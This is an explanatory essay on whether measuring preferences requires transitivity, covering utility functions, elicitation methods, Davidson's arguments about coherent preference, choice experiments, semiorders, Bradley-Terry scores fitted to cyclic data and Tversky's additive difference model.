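# Does Measuring Preferences Require Transitivity, and What Do Cyclic Preferences Mean?

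## How are preferences turned into numbers, and what is a cycle?

A preference is a comparison an agent makes between options, such as preferring tea to coffee or one job to another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers often summarise many such comparisons by giving each option a number, its utility, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has cyclic preferences, and no assignment of one number to each option can match them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure preferences. The philosopher Donald Davidson saw a deeper problem, because he held that preferences must be transitive (roughly, free of such cycles) even to count as preferences.

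### The basic relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. An agent *strictly prefers* A to B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A above B. It is *indifferent* between them, written A ~ B, when it ranks them as equal. The notation A ≽ B covers both cases and means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. These terms are usually understood to mean that an agent cannot strictly prefer A to B and also B to A, or strictly prefer one option to another while being indifferent between them.

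Completeness and transitivity go beyond that minimum. An agent's preferences over a set of options are *complete* if, for every pair, the agent either prefers one option or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Strict preference and indifference are then transitive too, so an agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C also strictly prefers A to C.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) uses three forms of government as an example: timocracy (rule by lovers of honour), oligarchy and democracy. If ties are ignored, a person can prefer either option in each of the three pairs, which gives eight possible patterns of preference. Six of these are rankings with a first, second and third place. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, and transitivity rules them out. The share of patterns that are rankings falls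 quickly as options are added. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are rankings.

### How researchers elicit preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out what an agent prefers by asking it or watching it choose, rate, price or trade options. The simplest method is pairwise choice, in which the agent sees two options and picks one. Zhou and Hey (2017) point out in *Context matters* that a pairwise choice between two lotteries shows which one a person prefers but not by how much.

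Other methods try to get at the amount. In a price list, one side of the page holds a fixed lottery, say a 70% chance of £15, and the other side holds a sure sum that rises row by row from £1.50 to £15. The row at which the person switches to the sure sum brackets what the lottery is worth to them. Experimenters also ask for prices directly, often with a procedure due to Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The person names the most they would pay for a lottery, and a random device then draws a price. If the drawn price is below the named amount, the person buys the lottery at the drawn price, and otherwise nothing happens. The named amount settles whether the person buys but never what they pay, so someone who maximises expected utility does best by naming their true value. (Many people find this hard to follow, according to Zhou and Hey.)

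Surveys also use ratings, where people score options one at a time, and contingent valuation, where people say what they would pay for something they may have no chance to buy. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026) reviews both, along with regressions on life satisfaction, in which respondents do not compare options.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) puts similar questions to a language model, along with a description of a user's tastes. It uses two kinds of question. The first asks for the highest price the user would pay for an item. The second presents two priced offers and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. The sign of that change implies which offer the user prefers, and its size gives the strength of the preference in dollars.

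The methods do not always agree, and this matters for anyone looking for cycles. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

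People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher selling price for the long shot.

Together, the choice and the prices look like a cycle. The person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot at its price, prefers that price to the lower price of the safer bet, and values the safer bet at that lower price. But this is a cycle only if each stated price is worth the same to the person as the bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman checked this in 1990 and found that only 10% of such reversals were intransitive. In the other 90%, pricing and choosing had given different answers about the same bet, mostly because people priced the long shot so high that they would rather have had the money than the bet. An apparent cycle that combines answers from different methods is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

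### From comparisons to a utility function

A utility function u gives each option a number such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, such a function always exists. One such function scores each option by counting how many options in the set it beats or ties, including itself.

To see that this works, suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, A beats or ties everything that B does, so A's score is at least as high as B's. If the agent is indifferent between them, the same argument shows that B's score is at least as high as A's, so the scores are equal. If the agent strictly prefers A, then A's count also includes A itself, which B neither beats nor ties, so A's score is higher by at least one. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases. Someone who prefers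 tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and milk, and puts water last would give tea 4, coffee and milk 3 each, and water 1.

The result also holds for an infinite list of options, a theorem that *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) credits to Cantor. The number of options that a given option beats or ties can then be infinite, but one can give the nth option on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ and add up the weights instead. Sets too large to list need a further condition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* uses continuity, which roughly means that preferences do not jump when an option changes very slightly.

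A cycle rules out any such function. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then u(A) must exceed u(B), u(B) must exceed u(C), and u(C) must exceed u(A). That would make u(A) greater than itself, which is impossible. The count still gives each option a score, but all three score 2, because each beats one rival and ties itself. Equal scores would mean the agent is indifferent between the options, when in fact it prefers one to the other in every pair.

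### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Only the order of the numbers from the counting procedure matters. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 could be replaced with 1,000, 3 and 2 and still represent the same preferences. Utility of this kind is called *ordinal*. In *cardinal* utility, the size of the gaps between the numbers also has meaning.

Davidson and colleagues use an example to show why the sizes of the gaps between ranked outcomes matter. A congressman, Wright, has introduced a bill that funds only schools that do not discriminate by race. He would most like to pass the full bill, then to pass it without that clause, and would least like to see it defeated. The weakened bill is certain to pass, while the full one has one chance in three. His ranking alone does not tell him which to pursue. Suppose the weakened bill lies halfway in value between the other two outcomes, so that the three are worth 2,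 1 and 0. Pressing for the full bill is then worth a third of 2, or 2/3, and the weakened bill is worth 1, so he should compromise. He should hold out only if the gap between the full bill and the weakened one is more than twice the gap between the weakened bill and defeat.

Choices between lotteries make such steps measurable. If Wright would take the weakened bill for certain over a one-in-three chance of the full bill (with defeat otherwise), that choice puts a bound on the ratio of the two steps, and choices at other odds narrow the range. The economists' standard theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, lists conditions on such choices under which utility has an *interval scale*. On an interval scale the zero and the unit are arbitrary but everything else is fixed, just as geographers could move the zero meridian from Greenwich without changing any fact about the Earth. The first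 condition in the 1955 paper's version is that preferences are complete and transitive, so a cycle rules out this cardinal scale as well as the ordinal one.

### Mr. S. and his three jobs

The same paper contains an example of a cycle and the reasons for it. A cynical department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs.

| Job | Rank | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Full professor | $5,000 |
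| b | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| c | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers a to b because the higher rank brings more prestige and the difference in pay is small. He prefers b to c for the same reason. But between c and a the difference in pay is $1,000, which he finds large enough to outweigh rank, so he prefers c to a.

None of these preferences is silly on its own, and Davidson and colleagues allow that each reason may be a good one, but the preferences are odd in combination. The gaps in rank and pay are both twice as large between a and c as between a and b. If two steps in rank matter to Mr. S. twice as much as one, then $1,000 must matter to him more than twice as much as $500. Perhaps it does, or perhaps he ignores small differences in salary until they add up.

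Davidson and colleagues count a choice as rational if the agent prefers no other available option to the one it picks. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever job he accepts, he prefers one of the others. The department head soon finds a way to charge him to switch.

### What is not a cycle

Some patterns look like Mr. S.'s and are different. One involves indifference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Prepare 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more. The person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference here is not transitive, and a utility function of the ordinary kind does not exist. But every strict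 preference the person has points the same way, towards less sugar. A cycle in the sense that applies to Mr. S. has a strict preference at every link. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "cyclic preferences" more broadly, for any closed chain with at least one strict link, and on that usage the coffee cups would count.)

The usual explanation, which Suzuki sets out, is that the person has a threshold of discrimination and has a preference only when the difference in utility is big enough to notice. Davidson and colleagues, however, argued that someone who truly held neighbouring cups to be equal in value would swap the best for the worst through a series of even trades, which is inconsistent with thinking the best one better. They required the person only to accept that there is a difference in value somewhere along the row, even if he could not taste a difference between neighbours.

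A person may have no view on whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, which is different from ranking them equal. Further thought may settle the question, or may be able to settle it in more than one way, or the two works may differ so much in kind that nothing can settle it. Davidson and colleagues dealt with missing comparisons by restricting each ranking to options that the agent can compare.

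Forcing an agent to choose can easily make missing preferences look like a cycle. If an agent has no view on any of the three pairs formed from three options and answers each by tossing a fair coin, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so it will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. This is a reason to allow other answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares two ways of questioning language models about their values. In one, the model must pick a side. In the other, it may also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", which lets it report that it is indifferent or that the question is underspecified.

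### Choices and dispositions

Mr. S. might also have changed his mind. The department head asks the three questions one after another, and Mr. S. may have come to care more about money between the second and the third. If so, he had one transitive ranking before the change and a different one after it, and the cycle comes only from combining answers from both.

Davidson and colleagues saw that this possibility could make transitivity untestable. If a preference is just a single choice, and choices happen at different times, each choice could come from a transitive ranking that no longer holds by the next question. No set of choices could then show how a person ranks more than two options, and none could show that the ranking is cyclic.

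They preferred to treat a preference as a disposition, a lasting tendency that characterises a person (or a firm, or a country) over some period. On this view a choice is evidence of a preference, not the preference itself. Mr. S.'s three answers are evidence that his preferences are cyclic, but learning that he had changed his mind about a and c after the first two questions would be a reason to withdraw that conclusion. They thought that what else should count as evidence, and whether to include a person's introspective reports, depends on the subject matter and on which kind of evidence predicts best.

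If a preference is a disposition, asking the three questions once gives only weak evidence of a cycle, and the obvious next step is to ask again. Suppose Mr. S. gives the same three answers for the same three reasons next week and the week after. Then no utility function fits his answers. It is less clear whether his preferences are impossible to measure, or only impossible to measure with one number per job. It is also unclear what the cycle shows about him. He may be making a mistake, he may have a defensible preference that is cyclic, or, if Davidson was right, there may be no preference among these jobs to find.

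## Why did Davidson think that preference must be transitive?

In 1955 Davidson and his co-authors described Mr. S. as a man who has cyclic preferences and is irrational for having them. By 1974 Davidson doubted that anyone could say clearly what would show that a person had such preferences. In between, he ran experiments on choice and lost confidence in what they tested. He came to think that the principles of decision theory, including transitivity, are more like the principles that make it possible to measure length than like hypotheses about people. Most of his essays arguing for this are in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), and his later work on irrationality is in *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

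### The analogy with length

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson argued that strict laws can't connect mental events with physical ones. Part of his reason was that mental and physical concepts each depend on their own principles, which must largely hold before anyone can apply the concepts at all. Such principles are *constitutive*, and he used length as an example.

One constitutive principle of length is that "longer than" is transitive. Davidson labels it (L):

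(L) If x is longer than y, and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z.

The same is true of "heavier than" and "later than", so (L) cannot be all there is to length. Something has to connect the word with what people can observe. Let O(x, y) stand for the result of some observable test. Davidson leaves the test open, but it might be that x sticks out beyond y when someone lays the two side by side with one end level. He then adds a postulate, (M):

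(M) If O(x, y), then x is longer than y.

Together, (L) and (M) imply a strong claim about the world. Suppose someone tests three rods and finds O(a, b), O(b, c) and O(c, a). By (M), a is longer than b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a. By (L), the first two imply that a is longer than c. But two rods cannot each be longer than the other. So if (L) and (M) are both true, no three objects will ever give these results, even though nothing in the definition of the test rules them out.

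What should someone say who gets these results anyway? Davidson considers three answers:

- **(L) is false.** Then numbers can no longer record even which of two things is longer. Nor would the trouble stay with these three rods. Davidson says that, given a few more assumptions essential to measuring length, no object at all has a consistent rank unless (L) holds without exception. To give up (L) is to be left with no use for the concept of length.
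- **(M) is false, so the test was a bad one.** But the test was what distinguished "longer than" from "heavier than", and without it one no longer knows what it meant to call one rod longer than another.
- **The rods are not rigid.** Perhaps c warmed up and expanded between its two comparisons. The theory applies only to rigid objects, so (L) and (M) both survive.

Davidson argued that nothing forces us to choose any of the three answers, although blaming the rods looks easiest and is probably where anyone would start in a real laboratory. The concept of length depends on several principles together, and he thought it distorts the theory to ask whether each one is analytic (true by virtue of meaning) or synthetic (true because of how the world happens to be). The whole set of laws partly constitutes the idea of a system of rigid, everyday-sized objects. The three awkward results count against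 the set as a whole without showing which law to give up.

### Why attitudes come in patterns

In the same essay Davidson extends his point about rods to people. Just as we can't assign a length to a thing unless a comprehensive theory holds of things of that sort, he says, we can't attribute a belief or desire to a person except as part of a workable theory of that person's beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions. His argument about preference rests on this holism about attitudes.

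In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson describes an experimenter who offers someone an apple and a pear. The person points to the apple, and the experimenter writes down that he chose the apple. In doing so, the experimenter assumes that the person meant to point, that he meant the pointing to indicate a choice, and that he believed the thing in front of him was an apple. Believing that one is choosing the best apple in a box also differs from believing that one is choosing the largest, even when the largest is the best. The experimenter can't tell any of this from the movement of a finger alone, so he has to rely on what else the person seems to believe and want.

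Measuring a rod also relies on background theory, but Davidson made a stronger claim about attitudes, that an attitude has its *content* (what it is a belief or desire about) because of its place in the pattern. His example in "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985) is the belief that it is about to rain. If having that belief gave a person who wanted to stay dry no tendency at all to do something like carry an umbrella, there would be much less reason to count it as a belief about rain. In "Mental Events", he wrote that "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about", meaning that when enough such connections fail, the person has no belief left to be wrong or inconsistent about.

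The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains why the pattern must be coherent. There are indefinitely many ways to be wrong or illogical. If an interpreter allows that a person might be mostly irrational, many combinations of beliefs, desires and word meanings will fit everything the person does, and the interpreter will have no basis for choosing among them. To attribute anything to the person, the interpreter must assume that the person is mostly consistent, mostly right, and mostly wants things that make sense to want. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, although Davidson thought the interpreter has no choice but to make it.

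How much coherence this requires is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strong reading requires the interpreter to maximise agreement with the person. A weaker reading fixes only very basic constraints of logic and meaning. It lets people vary more in their practical reasoning, and more still in what they want and value. Both readings rule out a person who is irrational most of the time. But the weaker reading is most permissive about preferences, so an argument for transitivity needs more than a general appeal to charity.

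### From coherence to transitive preference

In "Psychology as Philosophy", Davidson tried to supply it from decision theory. What a person chooses depends both on how much he values the outcomes and on how likely he thinks they are, and an observer who knows neither seems to be stuck. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had found a way out in the 1920s. Offer someone these two options:

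| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If it rains | $1,000 | a kick |
| If it doesn't rain | a kick | $1,000 |

Suppose he is indifferent between them. If p is the probability he gives to rain and u is his utility function, then

p·u($1,000) + (1 − p)·u(kick) = p·u(kick) + (1 − p)·u($1,000),

which rearranges to (2p − 1)(u($1,000) − u(kick)) = 0. He does not value the money and the kick equally, so p must be 1/2. The experimenter can now use rain as if it were a fair coin to scale the person's values, and then use the values to scale his other probabilities.

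Davidson was interested in how much Ramsey's method assumes. Rain serves as a fair coin only if the person would not care which of two outcomes came with rain and which came without it, whatever the outcomes were, and only if his choices in general follow the theory. On this method, even saying that he thinks rain as likely as not requires accepting a detailed theory about the whole pattern of his choices. Davidson saw the same structure in the measurement of length, temperature and mass, where assigning even one number assumes that a tight set of conditions holds. He concluded that conditions of consistency and rational coherence define where concepts such as belief and desire apply.

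Transitivity is one of those conditions. Davidson says it would be hard to describe, in convincing detail, an experiment that would persuade us that "heavier than" is not transitive. He calls the case of preference "not as extreme", but he doubts that anyone could spell out what evidence would show that a person who hadn't changed his mind had a cycle of preferences among three options "at a given time". His reason is that it makes no good sense to attribute a preference except against a background of coherent attitudes.

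The words "at a given time" matter because Mr. S. might have changed his mind between questions. Asking him again would help, and Davidson had tried something similar.

### The experiment with Carlsmith

Davidson ran the experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith after several years of testing versions of Ramsey's theory. Subjects made every possible pairwise choice within a small set of options, then faced the same pairs again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that people could not remember what they had chosen. The experimenters paid out only at the end, so that nobody could learn from winning or losing. They then looked for cycles in each subject's choices from each session.

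The subjects became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions all of them were almost perfectly consistent, although nobody had told them anything about their earlier answers. To Davidson's surprise, almost no cycles remained when he pooled each subject's choices from all the sessions and took the option chosen more often in each pair as the one the person really preferred. It looked as if people had had consistent values from the start and had got better at choosing in line with them.

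The subjects cannot simply have been guessing, because guessing would have produced about as many cycles in the sixth session as in the first. It is hard to know what else the result shows, since Davidson reports neither the number of subjects nor how many cycles they produced in the first session. Suppes (1985), who had run experiments with Davidson, objected in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that Davidson had described the study casually and discussed transitivity only briefly, though psychologists had investigated hardly any question more thoroughly.

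Davidson drew two conclusions, one of which was a problem for his own research. Ramsey's theory describes a person's preferences at a moment and can predict later choices only if those preferences don't change, but merely being asked had changed how people chose. Davidson could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

Davidson's other conclusion concerned the experimenter. Because the cycles faded without any teaching, he was inclined to say that they had only ever been apparent. He was also inclined to treat the odd choices as slips of perception or execution, since the pooled choices were consistent. Both readings are natural, and both protect transitivity. Davidson argued that anyone who describes the subjects as choosing and preferring is already committed to finding a large degree of consistency in what they do, so he did not think such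 readings were possible only because the data were open to interpretation.

The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Majority choices can also form cycles, and if they had done so here, the results would have been much harder to interpret in the same way.

### What do experiments on choice test?

"Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976) contains Davidson's fullest account of why he lost faith in such experiments. Carl Hempel had argued that explaining an action by the agent's reasons relies on an empirical assumption that the agent is rational. Davidson had once believed something similar. If "prefers" is given a clear behavioural meaning, such as "picks when offered both", decision theory becomes a powerful empirical theory that is easy to test and plainly false. He and his colleagues had been content with a version that was more or less true for a very limited set of options. They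 had many ways to account for results that did not fit. For example, the subject might not have seen B offered alongside A as the same option as B offered alongside C, might have thought a coin less likely to land heads after five throws than before the first, or might have misunderstood the instructions.

Another experiment, which Davidson ran with the economist Jacob Marschak, raised a different difficulty. It tested whether two ways of scaling a person's utilities agreed. One was Ramsey's method, and the other used how often the person picked one option over another, on the theory that the more he prefers an option, the more often he will pick it. Davidson says the results were inscrutable, but he was more troubled that he did not see how even a clear disagreement would have shown which scale measured utility.

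Davidson eventually decided that one can take such experiments as tests of decision theory, but that it is at least as plausible to assume decision theory is true and take them as tests of a criterion of preference. This is the choice between (L) and (M) again. When picks form a cycle, an experimenter can conclude that preference is not transitive, or that picking was a poor guide to preference in these conditions. The options or the person's mind may also have changed between questions, which corresponds to the rods not being rigid.

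Davidson supports this with a result that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had obtained in Jerusalem. Almost all their subjects preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000, and almost all preferred a 1 in 10 chance of $1,000 to a 1 in 5 chance of $400. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that u($400) is more than half of u($1,000), and the second implies that it is less than half, so no utility function fits both. Tversky pointed out, however, that this reasoning assumes the sums of money fully describe the outcomes. Winning nothing when one could have had $400 for sure may be worse than just winning nothing, and if so, the contradiction disappears. He added that, without some limit on how an experimenter may describe outcomes, the experimenter can always describe them so that the choices satisfy the axioms.

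Davidson said that he did not want to call decision theory necessarily true, or analytic, or part of what "prefers" means, "if only because I understand none of them". As a graduate student at Harvard, he had taken a seminar with W. V. Quine, the best-known critic of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and had assumed that Quine was right. More modestly, he asked what it would mean to measure a length with a number if length were not transitive. Perhaps we could "find or invent an answer", but until someone does, we have to try to interpret "longer than" so that it comes out transitive. He thought the same was true of "preferred to".

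### The argument in steps

Put together from these essays, the argument runs as follows.

1. To attribute a preference to someone, an observer must interpret what the person says and does, and this involves attributing beliefs, intentions and other preferences at the same time.
2. Each of these attitudes has its content through its connections with the others, so the observer can attribute any of them only if the whole pattern is largely coherent.
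3. For preferences, being coherent includes being transitive.
4. Anyone who has preferences therefore has largely transitive ones.
5. Choices that form a cycle are evidence of cyclic preferences only if choosing is a good test of preferring, the options stayed the same, and the person did not change his mind.
6. Until someone explains what preferring would be without transitivity, an observer who meets such choices should question those assumptions before giving up transitivity.
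7. So it is unclear what would show that a person had cyclic preferences at a single time.

Holism supports the demand for coherence, but the claim that coherent preferences are transitive needs separate support. For that, Davidson relies mainly on the comparison with length, which he admits is imperfect. In 1976 he also mentioned that people with irrational preferences will accept bets that are sure to lose by their own standards, but by 1985 he said that this argument needs many questionable assumptions. The word "largely" also leaves room for some failures of transitivity.

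### How a person can still be irrational

Davidson accepted that people can be inconsistent. In "Incoherence and Irrationality", he considers only people who go against their own standards, and argues that no single attitude is irrational on its own. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket believing that it will win may have inside information. His belief is irrational only if he also believes that the ticket has one chance in many. Likewise, Mr. S.'s three preferences are each reasonable and conflict only as a set.

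Davidson thinks consistency is Mr. S.'s own standard as well as the decision theorist's. He imagines a similar dispute with someone choosing among three houses to rent, and concludes that he was wrong to try to make the other person admit that he ought to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone already accepts them, whether they know it or not. By this he means that a creature whose thoughts and choices did not mostly conform to such principles would have no preferences to discuss. People need not be able to state the principles or have decided to adopt them. Someone who violates them therefore departs from his own usual way of thinking, and calling him irrational does not depend on anyone else's values.

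This leaves the puzzle of how a person can have conflicting attitudes that are all active at once, when the content of those attitudes is supposed to depend on their fitting together. There is not much to explain if the person is consistent on Monday and inconsistent on Tuesday. In "Deception and Division" (1986), Davidson describes a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not bald. It does not follow that the man believes he is both bald and not bald. Davidson thought that nothing a person said or did could justify attributing such an obviously contradictory belief to them. But the man can hold the two beliefs without ever putting them together.

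To explain what keeps them apart, Davidson proposed that the mind has partly independent divisions. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) he considers a man who has moved a branch in a park, fears that somebody may trip over it in its new place, and goes back to return it to where he found it. The man judges that, all things considered, the trip is not worth the trouble. His wish to move the branch is a good reason for going, but he has already weighed it and found it too weak. The wish then causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best. Davidson locates the irrationality here, because the wish gives the man a reason to ignore the principle but is not a reason against the principle itself.

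There is nothing strange about one person's mental state causing another person's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your desire to see the flower, but it is not your reason for wanting to see it. Davidson suggested that something similar happens within one mind. Each division of the mind has its own supporting beliefs and desires and is more consistent than the mind as a whole, and one division can affect another without giving it a reason. He did not think of the divisions as little agents, and he allowed them to overlap, so that one belief could belong to several.

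He also admitted that this proposal is in tension with the principle of charity, since it allows for inconsistency in a mind that an interpreter can understand only by finding it consistent. He thought that small lapses are easy to understand when the background makes sense, but that the larger lapses are, the more they undermine the description of the person as having beliefs and desires at all. He didn't list the basic principles or say how many lapses would be too many.

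Davidson did not work this out for preferences, and his essays suggest different answers about someone like Mr. S. In 1974 he doubted that we could say what would show that a person had even one cycle of preferences at a single time. His account of irrationality from the 1980s seems to allow such a cycle, as a local failure in a person whose other preferences are mostly consistent.

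## Can preferences be measured without transitivity?

Davidson allowed that someone might find or invent a way to measure preferences that are not transitive. Tversky (1969) had already given part of an answer in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which describes a model that uses numbers to represent cyclic preferences. Fishburn (1996), in *Preference Structures and Their Numerical Representations*, surveys several more, some of them his own. These models assign numbers to pairs of options rather than single options. To see why that matters, we can start with ordinary scores and ask how far they must be loosened before they can describe Mr. S.

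### One score for each option

A cycle rules out a utility function, and Tversky points out that the source of the scores makes no difference. An agent might add up the merits of each option, multiply them, or go by gut feeling, but if it gives each option one number and always picks the higher number, its choices are transitive. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) lists several theories of choice between gambles that work this way, including expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people really choose. None of these theories can account for a systematic cycle, whatever their parameter values.

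When there are too many options to list, even complete and transitive preferences may not be representable by a utility function. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, give an example that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose an agent ranks options by amount, which can be any real number, and breaks ties by preferring blue to red. Its preferences are complete and transitive. A utility function would have to leave a gap between the red and blue versions of each amount, and the gaps for different amounts could not overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer.

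### Scores with a threshold

Luce loosened the link between scores and preferences for agents like his coffee drinker, who cannot tell neighbouring cups apart. In the simplest version of his idea, the agent prefers x to y when u(x) − u(y) is greater than some fixed threshold. Aleskerov and colleagues report a theorem of Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes about when this works. For a finite set of options, suitable scores and a threshold exist exactly when the agent's preferences meet three conditions:

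- It does not prefer any option to itself.
- If it prefers x to y and z to w, then it prefers x to w or z to y.
- If it prefers x to y and y to z, then for any other option w, it prefers x to w or w to z.

Preferences that meet these conditions form a *semiorder*. The last condition makes sense in the case of the coffee cups. If x is noticeably better than y, and y is noticeably better than z, then x and z are more than two thresholds apart, so no cup can be within one threshold of both.

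Strict preference is always transitive in a semiorder, even when indifference isn't. Suppose the agent prefers x to y and y to z. The second condition then requires it to prefer either x to z or y to y. Since it can't prefer y to y, it prefers x to z.

One might hope that a more flexible threshold would make room for a cycle. Luce allowed the threshold to depend on the level of utility, and Aleskerov and colleagues consider a model with a separate threshold t(x, y) for every pair. The thresholds can be any size as long as they are not negative. For Mr. S.'s cycle, this model would require

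u(a) − u(b) > t(a, b),
u(b) − u(c) > t(b, c),
u(c) − u(a) > t(c, a).

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to at least zero, so the three inequalities cannot all be true. The model can describe any acyclic preferences over a finite set, including those of an agent that prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z.

### Scores fitted to choice frequencies

People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so many researchers record how often an agent picks each option and fit a statistical model to the results. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score r and takes the probability of choosing x over y to be

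P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability gets closer to 100% as x's lead grows. An older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone uses a slightly different curve. In both models, as Tversky notes, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two pairings. So neither model can describe a cycle. (People who train language models on human comparisons often use Bradley-Terry scores, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, criticise the practice for this reason.)

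But fitting such a model to cyclic data still produces scores. Suppose an agent faces each pair 100 times and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 70 times each. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores for which each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each option wins 70 times against one alternative and 30 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins out of 200, which is what equal scores predict. The fitted model therefore gives A, B and C the same score, as it would for an agent that was indifferent between them and tossed a coin every time.

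A less symmetric cycle can be more misleading. Suppose the agent chooses 100 times between each pair, and picks A over B 80 times, B over C 70 times, and C over A 60 times. A gets the highest score with 120 wins, and B and C tie with 90 each.

| Comparison | Symmetric cycle: observed | Symmetric cycle: fitted | Uneven cycle: observed | Uneven cycle: fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
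| B over C | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

A researcher who looked only at the scores in the second case would report that A is the agent's favourite and that the agent would pick it over C 60% of the time, when the agent actually picked C over A 60% of the time. Fitted scores are therefore no evidence that the agent has an ordering. To test whether it has one, the researcher has to compare the model's predictions with the agent's choices, pair by pair.

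### Numbers for pairs

One can describe a cycle numerically by giving a number to each pair of options. Let f(x, y) be positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if it prefers y to x, and zero if it is indifferent, with larger absolute values for stronger preferences. Swapping the two options only changes the sign, so f(y, x) = −f(x, y), a property called *skew-symmetry*. An ordinary utility function u gives one such function, f(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), but there are many others.

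Assigning a number to each pair of options assumes almost nothing by itself. For any set of comparisons, cyclic or not, you can write 1 for every preference, −1 for its reverse and 0 for indifference, but that only restates the comparisons. The numbers begin to measure something when they have to obey further rules that let you predict some of them from others.

Tversky's *additive difference model* is one way to do this. The agent goes through the attributes of two options one at a time. For each attribute it takes the difference in subjective value, and a *difference function* determines how much a gap of that size counts. It then adds up the results. If uᵢ is the value scale for attribute i and gᵢ is the difference function, then

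f(x, y) = g₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + g₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + …

Each g is increasing, and a gap counts for as much when it is a disadvantage as when it is an advantage.

Davidson and colleagues gave ranks and salaries for Mr. S. but no strengths of preference. Suppose one academic rank is worth 1 to him and two ranks are worth 2, while a salary gap of $500 is worth 0.5 and a gap of $1,000 is worth 3.

| Comparison | Rank | Salary | f |
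| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| b over c | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| c over a | −2 | +3 | 1 |

All three numbers are positive, so this is the same cycle as before, but now his preference for c over a is twice as strong as each of the others. This is because, under his salary function, doubling the gap in pay multiplies its importance by six, while doubling the gap in rank only doubles its importance. If $1,000 had been worth 1 to him, f(c, a) would have been −1 and he would have ranked the jobs a, b, c.

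Tversky proved that the model always gives transitive preferences if options differ on only one attribute, and that if they differ on two, it does so exactly when the two difference functions have the same shape apart from a change of unit. To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose a gap of d on the first attribute counts the same as a gap of td on the second, for every d. Then an advantage of d on the first outweighs a disadvantage of e on the second whenever td is greater than e, so the agent is in effect ranking options by the single score t·u₁ + u₂. Mr. S. fails this condition because his function for rank is straight and his function for pay is curved. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues single out this combination in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) as a way to get cycles from two attributes.

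With three or more attributes the requirement is stricter, because every difference function has to be a straight line. An example that Fishburn takes from Kenneth May shows what goes wrong otherwise. In 1954 May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
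| y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Suppose the steps between levels are equal and all three attributes matter equally. Then x is one step ahead of y in intelligence, one step ahead in wealth, and two steps behind in looks. If a two-step gap counts exactly twice as much as a one-step gap, x and y tie. If it counts less than twice as much, x beats y, and by the same reasoning y beats z and z beats x. If it counts more than twice as much, the cycle runs the other way. So a nonlinear function produces a cycle even when it is the same for every attribute.

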